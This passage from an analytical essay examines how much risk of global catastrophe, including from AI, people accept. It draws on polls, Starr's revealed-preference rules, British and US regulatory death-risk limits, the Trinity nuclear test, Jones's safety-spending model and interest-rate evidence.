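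People can make the same mistake with a 10% risk of catastrophe. They can reasonably expect it not to happen, since the odds are nine to one against it, but they still have to account for the 10% in their decisions. Most ordinary plans don't force anyone to think about it. A 10% chance that nobody will live to collect a pension reduces its expected value by at most about a tenth, so saving for one may still be worthwhile. A much higher estimate is harder to ignore. One online writer, who thought AI would probably kill everyone within twenty years, wrote that he would probably never buy another pair of winter boots and no longer expected to raise a family. A critic replied that anyone whose estimate was below 50%, even if it was fairly high, should still expect to be able to raise children.

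Estimates of how far off a danger is can also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) compares forecasts from before and after the release of ChatGPT. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were asked when an AI catastrophe would happen if one happened this century, and their combined estimate moved from 2050 in November 2022 to 2038 in July 2023. Someone who trusted these forecasts and accepted the risk in 2022 because it seemed almost thirty years away would have thought it only about fifteen years away by July 2023.

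### Choosing a period for a 10% risk

Other experiments have found that people make more consistent choices about savings, insurance and lotteries when they consider many outcomes together. With investments, this broader view can encourage risk-taking because gains in good years offset losses in bad ones. It should discourage taking risks with extinction, since no number of good years could make up for it. Whether a larger number leads to a better decision depends on whether the period it covers matches the choice people have to make.

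If people can reconsider a policy every year, the yearly hazard is the right figure for each decision, provided they compare it with yearly costs and benefits. Suppose a precaution costs each person $100 a year and cuts the yearly hazard from 0.35% to 0.25%. Over thirty years, each person pays $3,000 and the total risk falls by about 2.7 percentage points. The price is roughly $1,000 per percentage point over either period. Comparing thirty years of costs with one year of benefits would make the precaution look absurdly expensive, and the reverse would make it look absurdly cheap.

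A yearly figure needn't be reassuring if people compare it with another yearly risk. A 20-year-old American has a 5.2% chance of dying from ordinary causes within thirty years, which averages about 0.18% a year. A catastrophe hazard of 0.35% a year is about twice that, so she can see how serious it is without converting it to a risk over decades.

If a decision can't be undone, as when a company launches a system that nobody could later control, the total risk is the better guide. Other decisions can be undone only for a time. A government that might be able to halt a research programme after five years, but not after fifteen, should add up the risk until the last date on which it could still stop.

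Someone who says she accepts a 10% risk over thirty years can use these conversions to test her answer. She can ask whether she would also accept a 0.35% risk each year for a thirtieth of the benefit. If she would accept one and refuse the other, her answer depends partly on the wording, and she would need to work out why before calling either number her threshold.

### Judging extinction against near-extinction

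People's thresholds also depend on how much worse they think extinction is than a disaster with survivors. In a set of studies published in 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked a total of 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to consider a version of Parfit's comparison between no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome but, unlike Parfit, thought the difference between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe was greater than the difference between the two catastrophes.

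More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when the disaster sterilised people instead of killing them, or when participants were asked to consider the long-term consequences. Most people held this view when extinction meant losing an extremely good future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber concluded that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering. People pay more attention to the future that would be lost when the example involves less death or suffering, or reminds them of the future.

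These answers show how a stated threshold could unintentionally leave out the future, though they don't show whether Parfit was right. A person who counts only immediate deaths would consider a 10% risk of extinction as bad as a 12.5% risk of a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, because each gives a random person a 10% chance of dying. She might change her answer once someone asked her about the people who might otherwise live later.

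The same studies help to explain why promises of a wonderful future can make people either more or less willing to accept the risk. Such promises raise the possible reward for taking the gamble, but they also make people more aware of what extinction would destroy. The reward may matter more if an extremely good future is possible only with a dangerous technology. But if people could reach that future later by a safer route, their hope for it becomes a reason to wait.

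### Polls that ask how much risk is acceptable

Pollsters very rarely ask representative samples for the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept. Surveys about AI in 2025 and 2026, and about nuclear power and other technologies, mostly measure worry, support for regulation or estimates of the danger. No representative poll seems to have established how many people would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe over several decades, so claims about what "most people" would accept go beyond the evidence.

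Measures of concern don't show how much risk people would accept. Mandel cites a survey of 305 technology developers, researchers, business leaders and others, in which 37% were more concerned than excited about the changes they expected by 2035, 18% were more excited than concerned, and 42% were equally both. Someone who is equally concerned and excited might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe or refuse a 0.01% risk. The respondents were also describing their overall feeling about many changes at once, and they weren't a representative sample of the public.

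Estimates of danger don't reveal a threshold for acceptable risk either. Mandel notes that in 2022, college graduates put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, close to the 3% that AI specialists gave. This agreement is unusual, because the public has often feared technologies such as nuclear power much more than experts have. Mandel thinks it is unclear why the two groups agree.

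One small online poll asked readers of an effective altruism forum for the lowest probability of doom at which developing AGI would be unacceptable. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can and often take an interest in extinction risks. The median answer was 1%. Only five to seven people answered this question, and they all chose to take part, so the result is almost no evidence of what the wider public thinks. Even in this small group, answers varied widely, with the poll's creator giving 80%.

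His answer is less extreme than it sounds because he counted as doom even futures in which AI peacefully took control and human welfare improved. He gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths and a 60% chance of disempowerment without them. If doom were divided in the same proportions at his 80% limit, about 16 of the 80 percentage points would involve mass deaths. He also wanted developers to pause once they had built AGI, which he thought would make the later stages safer. His threshold applied to that plan, and he might have given a much lower one without the pause.

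Other respondents probably had different outcomes in mind. About 80% of the 21 people who answered an earlier question didn't count disempowerment as doom. Only twelve people estimated the chance of a catastrophe with mass deaths, and their median answer was 15%. If these small groups held similar views, they thought the danger was about fifteen times higher than the acceptable limit. This is the reverse of the reasoning for accepting a 10% risk, even though the respondents had an unusually strong interest in what advanced AI might achieve.

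One reader objected to the question. If doom means that everyone dies, he argued, choosing a threshold amounts to saying what share of humanity one is willing to kill on average, and he thought it monstrous to accept even a million expected deaths. By that reasoning, the median limit of 1% would mean 80 million expected deaths. The poll's creator replied that even a 0.01% risk would be too high by that standard, and asked about the people whom AGI might save from poverty or other global disasters. He also asked whether the reader was objecting to one group deciding alone, and would feel differently if the United Nations voted to proceed. The poll hadn't specified who would decide, so respondents could have been setting a limit for a company, a government or all of humanity.

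People may also give a different answer when they picture themselves making the choice. The writer who had given up on winter boots imagined a button with a 60% chance of killing him and a 15% chance of sending him to a utopia for billions of years. He considered the average outcome far better than an ordinary life, but said he would be very scared to press it. A poll that asks only for an acceptable percentage can't show whether respondents imagined the outcome vividly or chose a number that sounds prudent.

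A more useful poll would specify the catastrophe, the period, the benefit, the alternatives and who decides. Pollsters could then ask a random half of the sample about the total risk over thirty years and the other half about the equivalent yearly risk. Chaudhry and colleagues' results suggest that people who see the total would be more cautious, perhaps by around ten percentage points, but nobody knows whether an effect measured with small sums of money would be the same for extinction.

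The answer format could affect the risk people say they would accept even more than the period does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, people who answered in odds gave far lower estimates of extinction risk than people who answered in percentages. If the format has the same effect on thresholds, someone who accepts "10%" on a scale from 0 to 100 might choose a far smaller number on a scale that includes one in a million. Pollsters could check by asking people to choose between two described policies instead of giving a number, since someone without a precise threshold may still know which policy they prefer.

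## What people, regulators and governments have accepted in practice

Few polls ask how much risk is acceptable, so some researchers have looked instead at the dangers people already live with. In his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to work out society's standards from accident statistics. He assumed that, through trial, error and correction, societies find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes. If that is true, the death rates of established activities show how much risk people will accept for the benefits.

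### Starr's rules and their critics

*Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes three findings from the 1969 paper. The public seems willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seem to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks. The acceptable risk seems to rise with the cube of the benefit, so people might accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

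About 0.9% of Americans die each year, mostly from disease. A 10% risk of catastrophe over thirty years comes to 0.35% a year, well below that rate, so someone might choose it for herself. But if people tolerate imposed risks only a thousandth as large as those they choose, the limit for anyone who hasn't chosen the risk is about 0.0009% a year, and 0.35% is almost 400 times too high.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Otway and Cohen got quite different results when they repeated the calculations with the same data. The cube rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the work. Because miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe job, Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for ordinary work. The remaining pay rose roughly in line with the risk. They also fitted separate curves to the voluntary and involuntary activities. The last column shows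 how much more benefit people would require under each rule to accept ten times the risk.

| Data | Acceptable risk rises with | Benefit needed for ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's rule | the cube of the benefit | 2.2 times |
| Miners' extra pay for danger | the benefit itself | 10 times |
| Voluntary activities | the benefit to the power of 1.8 | 3.6 times |
| Involuntary activities | about the sixth power of the benefit | 1.5 times |

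The curve for involuntary risks rests on only three points, for cars, airliners and electric power. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much of the economy depended on it, but Otway and Cohen showed that another reasonable method gives about $100. The new curves for voluntary and involuntary risks also cross, so the ratio between them is not a constant 1,000. These rules are too unstable to give much guidance about car travel, let alone a risk of extinction.

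Nobody could correct a policy after extinction, although smaller accidents may prompt some correction beforehand. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania caused no immediate deaths, yet Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that it greatly affected the structure and prospects of the whole nuclear industry. They suggest that people took it as a warning of possible future trouble. A danger that gives no such warning would not prompt this kind of correction.

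People may also put up with a risk they consider far too high. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands whether the risks of 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power, were acceptable, too high, or lower than they needed to be. A risk counted as acceptable if making the activity safer wouldn't be worth the cost. Participants considered most existing risks too high, and Slovic and colleagues report that later surveys found the same. They conclude that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits.

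People can call a risk too high in a questionnaire without giving anything up, and the same people might vote against the taxes or speed limits needed to reduce it. But the surveys do undermine the inference that people accept a risk because they live with it. Like the child beside the chemical plant, they may be unable to escape the danger, or nobody may have told them about it. Even Starr warned that authority or dogma could distort the public's acceptance of involuntary risks.

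The surveys support part of his account, since people say they would tolerate more risk from activities they see as highly beneficial. Choice also matters, but so do familiarity, control, how many people the danger could kill at once, and whether those at risk share in the benefits. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with about 80 Americans recruited online. The ranking of the risks had hardly changed in 35 years. Dread now had more influence on how risky something seemed, and dread depended more than before on whether a risk was involuntary and uncontrollable.

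Participants in the repeat study rated the benefits of nuclear power and motor vehicles almost equally, at 58 and 60. They rated nuclear power as riskier, at 64 against 50, although they were told to consider the risk of dying and cars kill far more people. A global catastrophe would be involuntary, deadly and beyond any individual's control, so people would probably demand more benefit for accepting that risk than for accepting an everyday danger with the same yearly death rate, though none of these studies covered extinction.

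### Official limits on the risk of death

Regulators sometimes cap the yearly risk of death that an industry may impose on one person. For hazardous industries, the consultancy Risktec lists limits of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, with any risk below 1 in a million "broadly acceptable" for both. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out its approach in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites with large amounts of dangerous chemicals, still refers to that document.

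HSE based its limit for workers on the kind of evidence Starr used. It chose 1 in 1,000 because that was close to the risk that the most exposed groups in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing already faced. Risktec considers this limit lenient for the oil and gas industry, where typical risks are lower.

In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted safety goals based on the risks people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents, and nuclear plants should add no more than 0.1% to the surrounding population's risk of fatal cancer. The NRC converts these goals to yearly risks of about 5 in 10 million for sudden death and 2 in 1 million for fatal cancer. The goals apply to its regulations as a whole, and a plant that misses them doesn't automatically lose its licence.

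European railway engineers use a principle called minimum endogenous mortality, which says that a new technical system must not add noticeably to the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die. That group is children between 5 and 15, and their rate is taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year. Because each person depends on many such systems, the usual limit for one system is a twentieth of that rate, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

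The table compares these limits with a 10% risk over thirty years of a catastrophe that kills everyone. That risk is about 1 in 285 a year.

| Rule | Yearly limit for one person | The same limit over 30 years | How far a 10% risk exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, workers | 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 3.5 times |
| HSE, public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 35 times |
| Railway principle | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03% | 350 times |
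| NRC, cancer | 2 in 1 million | 0.006% | 1,800 times |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million | 0.003% | 3,500 times |
| NRC, sudden death | 5 in 10 million | 0.0015% | 7,000 times |

If the whole 10% risk falls in a single year, as it does when a company launches a dangerous system, it is 100 times the annual limit for workers and 1,000 times the annual limit for the public.

The railway engineers compare a new risk with a healthy child's risk of death, so the high death rates of old age can't make it look small. The NRC's goals have no similar safeguard, because if more Americans died in road accidents, a reactor could impose a greater risk and still meet the goal. But the goals allow a reactor to add only 0.1% to the risks they compare it with. Even 0.1% of a 35-year-old American's entire risk of death over thirty years is about 0.014%, and a 10% risk is more than 700 times as high.

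### Why the official limits can mislead

A risk between one of HSE's upper limits and the broadly acceptable level is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues explain in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. In Britain, a company must therefore keep adding precautions until the next one would cost far more than the added safety is worth. A technology that posed the 10% risk would fail this requirement if a year's testing could make it much safer, even if no numerical limit applied.

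The limits also cover one source of danger at a time, and people accept higher risks from sources that benefit them more. Road crashes kill slightly more than 1 in 10,000 US residents a year, which is above HSE's limit for industrial risks to the public, yet few Americans want to close the roads. Surgeons perform operations that carry a risk of death of several per cent when the patient would probably die without surgery. If a dangerous technology could cure ageing, its supporters could reasonably ask regulators to treat it like medicine instead of like a chemical plant, but by that standard the people put at risk would also have to consent.

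Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, makes a similar point about all such comparisons, because people weigh a risk together with its benefits. In the usual form of the argument, he writes, a company claims that people should accept its technology because it is no more dangerous than something they already do. This annoys the audience. He cites a well-known guide to risk comparisons that contains repeated warnings, in capital letters, that using its tables this way could badly damage the user's credibility.

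His objection also applies to people who use the official limits to argue against a gamble. The table shows that a 10% risk is extremely high by industrial standards, but it can't show that no benefit would justify the risk. Fischhoff finds little evidence that cautious people want no risk at all, as their critics sometimes claim. He adds that people have no reason to accept even a small risk if they can avoid it and get nothing in return.

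Most of these rules also fail to account for how many people die together, because they limit the risk to each person. If a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, a 10% chance of it over thirty years gives each person a yearly risk of about 1 in 2,850. That is within HSE's limit for workers.

HSE has a stricter standard for large accidents. It considers an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. A 10% risk spread evenly over thirty years has a yearly chance about 18 times that limit. If the limit fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that kills 8 billion people would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. HSE has not proposed such a figure, and it wrote the rule for sites such as factories and refineries.

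The estimates behind the limits are also better than those behind most forecasts of catastrophe. Engineers can test valves and count pipe failures, though they still need judgement to fill the gaps, and Fischhoff calls even the most sophisticated risk analyses "exercises in disciplined guesswork". A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has far less evidence. A regulator who demanded proof that the risk was below 1 in 10,000 might therefore reject the technology even if the true risk was lower, because nobody could prove that it was.

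### The first nuclear test

Governments have rarely had to decide whether to take a small risk of killing everyone. The clearest case is the first nuclear test, Trinity, which the United States carried out in New Mexico in July 1945. Physicists in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, had wondered whether the explosion might start a chain reaction in the air and end life on Earth.

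Most of the Manhattan Project physicists who considered whether the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere thought it wouldn't. According to Häggström, three of them examined the question more closely because so much was at stake. Their report found that ignition was very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but Häggström stresses that those in charge of the test didn't know this.

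The last sentence of the written report shows that doubts remained among people who knew the calculations, some of which went back to 1942. But the report dates from 1946, a year after the explosion, so the project's leaders can't have read that sentence beforehand and ignored it.

No document from the time seems to record the highest probability of catastrophe that the Manhattan Project's leaders would have accepted. Writers usually quote a figure from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton, one of those leaders. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that there was never any such probability, because igniting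 the atmosphere was impossible. Compton may have been expressing his confidence as a number, or Buck may have misunderstood him.

If Buck's account is right, Compton's limit of three in a million was about 33,000 times lower than 10%. At the world population of 1945, that risk meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, in a war that had killed tens of millions. Germany had already surrendered, so the original fear that it would build the bomb first no longer applied. A few officials made the decision in secret, and the people they put at risk had no chance to object, so Trinity is evidence only of what those officials would accept, not the public.

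A limit of three in a million is also much lower than anyone could have verified. Suppose there was one chance in 1,000 that the calculations contained a serious mistake, and one chance in 100 that the atmosphere would ignite if they did. The risk would then have been ten in a million, over three times Compton's supposed limit, however reassuring the calculations were. Such mistakes do happen: a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

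Häggström compares the Trinity report with the one OpenAI published when it released GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI wrote that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources without human help, but that it needed more research to fully understand such risks. A company can withdraw a model if early users find something alarming, whereas nobody could have stopped a burning atmosphere.

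The decision-makers did not publish a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe in either case. Later in 2023, OpenAI adopted rules that rated each model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, such as cybersecurity and the ability to act independently. The highest of the four ratings determined what the company could do with the model. These rules limit what a model can do but don't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so nobody could check them against a limit like HSE's.

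### What Americans gave up during Covid

A society can also show how much it values safety by what it gives up. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones points out that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic as people cut back their activity in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. He argues that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile for AI, because many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade is at least 0.3%.

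He acknowledges that the comparison leaves out a good deal. The pandemic was fairly short, and few people believe that 4% was exactly the right amount to give up. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the precautions, so giving up that income didn't remove the whole danger. Covid also mostly killed older people, who on average had fewer years to lose. And someone who stayed at home during the pandemic lowered her own risk, whereas one person's sacrifice does almost nothing to protect her from a global catastrophe.

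Jones gets a much larger figure from the value of a statistical life. American agencies use about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). By the same arithmetic, a 0.3% risk would justify giving up $30,000 each. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up comes to about $3,400 each. In 2020, Jones and the economists Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used a more careful model and estimated, assuming a death rate of 0.44%, that Americans would have given up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic entirely.

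Multiplying these amounts to price a 10% risk gives totals too large to be a yearly budget, because people can't spend more than the economy produces. Ten times $100,000 is $1 million a person, or about twelve years of GDP. The Covid comparison gives 133% of GDP, since 10% is about 33 times 0.3%.

The method fails because the value of a statistical life comes from trades in which people give up a little income to reduce tiny risks. Someone who has already given up half her income misses the next $1,000 far more. Each extra dollar also buys less safety as spending increases, because researchers use the best ideas first. Some of the danger may remain however much people spend.

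Jones's model allows for all of this. In his main case, a single extinction risk arrives in ten years. Unlimited spending could halve it, and spending one year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. People alive today count only their own lives, and γ is 2. The first three rows show his results, and the last uses the same formula with a 10% risk.

| Risk without spending | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
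|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| 10% | about 40% | about 5.3% |

A tenfold increase in the risk, from 1% to 10%, therefore justifies only about two and a half times as much spending. If the 10% is spread evenly over thirty years, the first decade carries a risk of about 3.5%, and the formula gives 29% of GDP for that decade. These amounts would be very large even for a country at war, and they depend on guesses about how much extinction risk a year's GDP could remove, which nobody has measured.

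To allow for this uncertainty, Jones ran the model ten million times with different assumptions and risks of up to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs, it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was tiny or the spending hardly reduced it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. He concludes that people are very likely spending too little on reducing AI risk, even if they care only about themselves.

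Low spending may not show that society accepts the danger, though someone following Starr might argue that it does. During the pandemic, the same society gave up 4% of GDP in response to a much smaller risk of death. The difference may reflect how visible each danger was, whether people believed the forecasts, and who would have had to pay, as well as how much risk people were willing to accept.

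What people would pay to avoid a risk also differs from what they would demand to accept it, because their income limits the payment but the compensation may have no limit. In Jones's earlier model, a planner with a γ of 2 would refuse a 10% risk of extinction even in return for infinite wealth, unless people also lived longer. So $1 million isn't necessarily a fair price for imposing the risk just because nobody could pay that much to avoid it.

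### Saving, insurance and interest rates

In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that expecting a catastrophe would raise real interest rates, which are interest rates minus inflation. People who think they may be dead in twenty years might save less and spend more now, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer also have less reason to save. Long-term real rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go very badly or very well.

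A standard formula puts the real interest rate at

r = ρ + γg + h,

where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth rate of consumption and h is the annual hazard of extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish reported that countries and periods with higher real rates did tend to see faster growth afterwards. Since long-term real rates were low when they wrote, they concluded that markets were not expecting AI to transform or destroy the world within the next few decades.

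The argument works best against forecasts of imminent doom. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, would add almost seven percentage points to the rate, which investors could hardly miss. A 10% risk over thirty years would add only 0.35 points. The real yield on 30-year American government bonds rose by about two points during 2022, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation. A 10% risk would be hard to detect in such figures because its effect would be about a sixth of the size of that one year's rise.

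Markets might also respond too weakly to a danger that investors expect. An investor who expects the world to end can profit only by spending borrowed money before it does, and few lenders offer large loans that need no repayment for decades. Even a perfect market would reveal only how much risk investors expect, not whether they accept it. Someone who thinks a 10% risk is outrageous has the same reason to save less as someone who thinks it is worth taking.

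The effect on one person's plans would also be small. By the same formula, if a saver with a γ of 2 comes to expect a 10% risk of extinction over thirty years, she should lower the planned ratio of her spending at the end of that period to her spending today by about 5%. She might do this by retiring slightly earlier or taking a longer holiday each year. She may therefore sincerely believe in the 10% risk even if her savings look normal.

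The insurance people buy is even weaker evidence of the risks they accept. Life insurance protects a family that outlives the policyholder, so it is worthless if everyone dies together. Home insurance usually excludes war and nuclear accidents, and after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, the insurer might not be able to pay anyway. A person who worries about such events therefore has no reason to buy more cover than her neighbours. She might store food or move away from a likely target, but only if she expects a disaster that people could survive.

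The best evidence on private saving comes from studies of the fear of nuclear war. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had saved less when the Doomsday Clock, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' indicator of the danger of global disaster, stood closer to midnight. The clock had moved only a few times since 1947, so other changes in the economy might explain the pattern. In 1993 he and the political scientist Bruce Russett partly avoided this problem by using a survey of individuals, and found that people whose fear of nuclear war had declined tended to save more.

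These results suggest that the fear of a shared catastrophe can affect how people handle money. They don't show how much someone who puts the risk at 10% would change their behavior, and no study seems to have compared the savings of such people with those of people who give much lower estimates. Researchers would have to separate the effect of the forecast from the effects of age, income and optimism about technology. Someone who expects AI to make her rich might also save less, so researchers couldn't tell from savings alone whether a person was hopeful or afraid.
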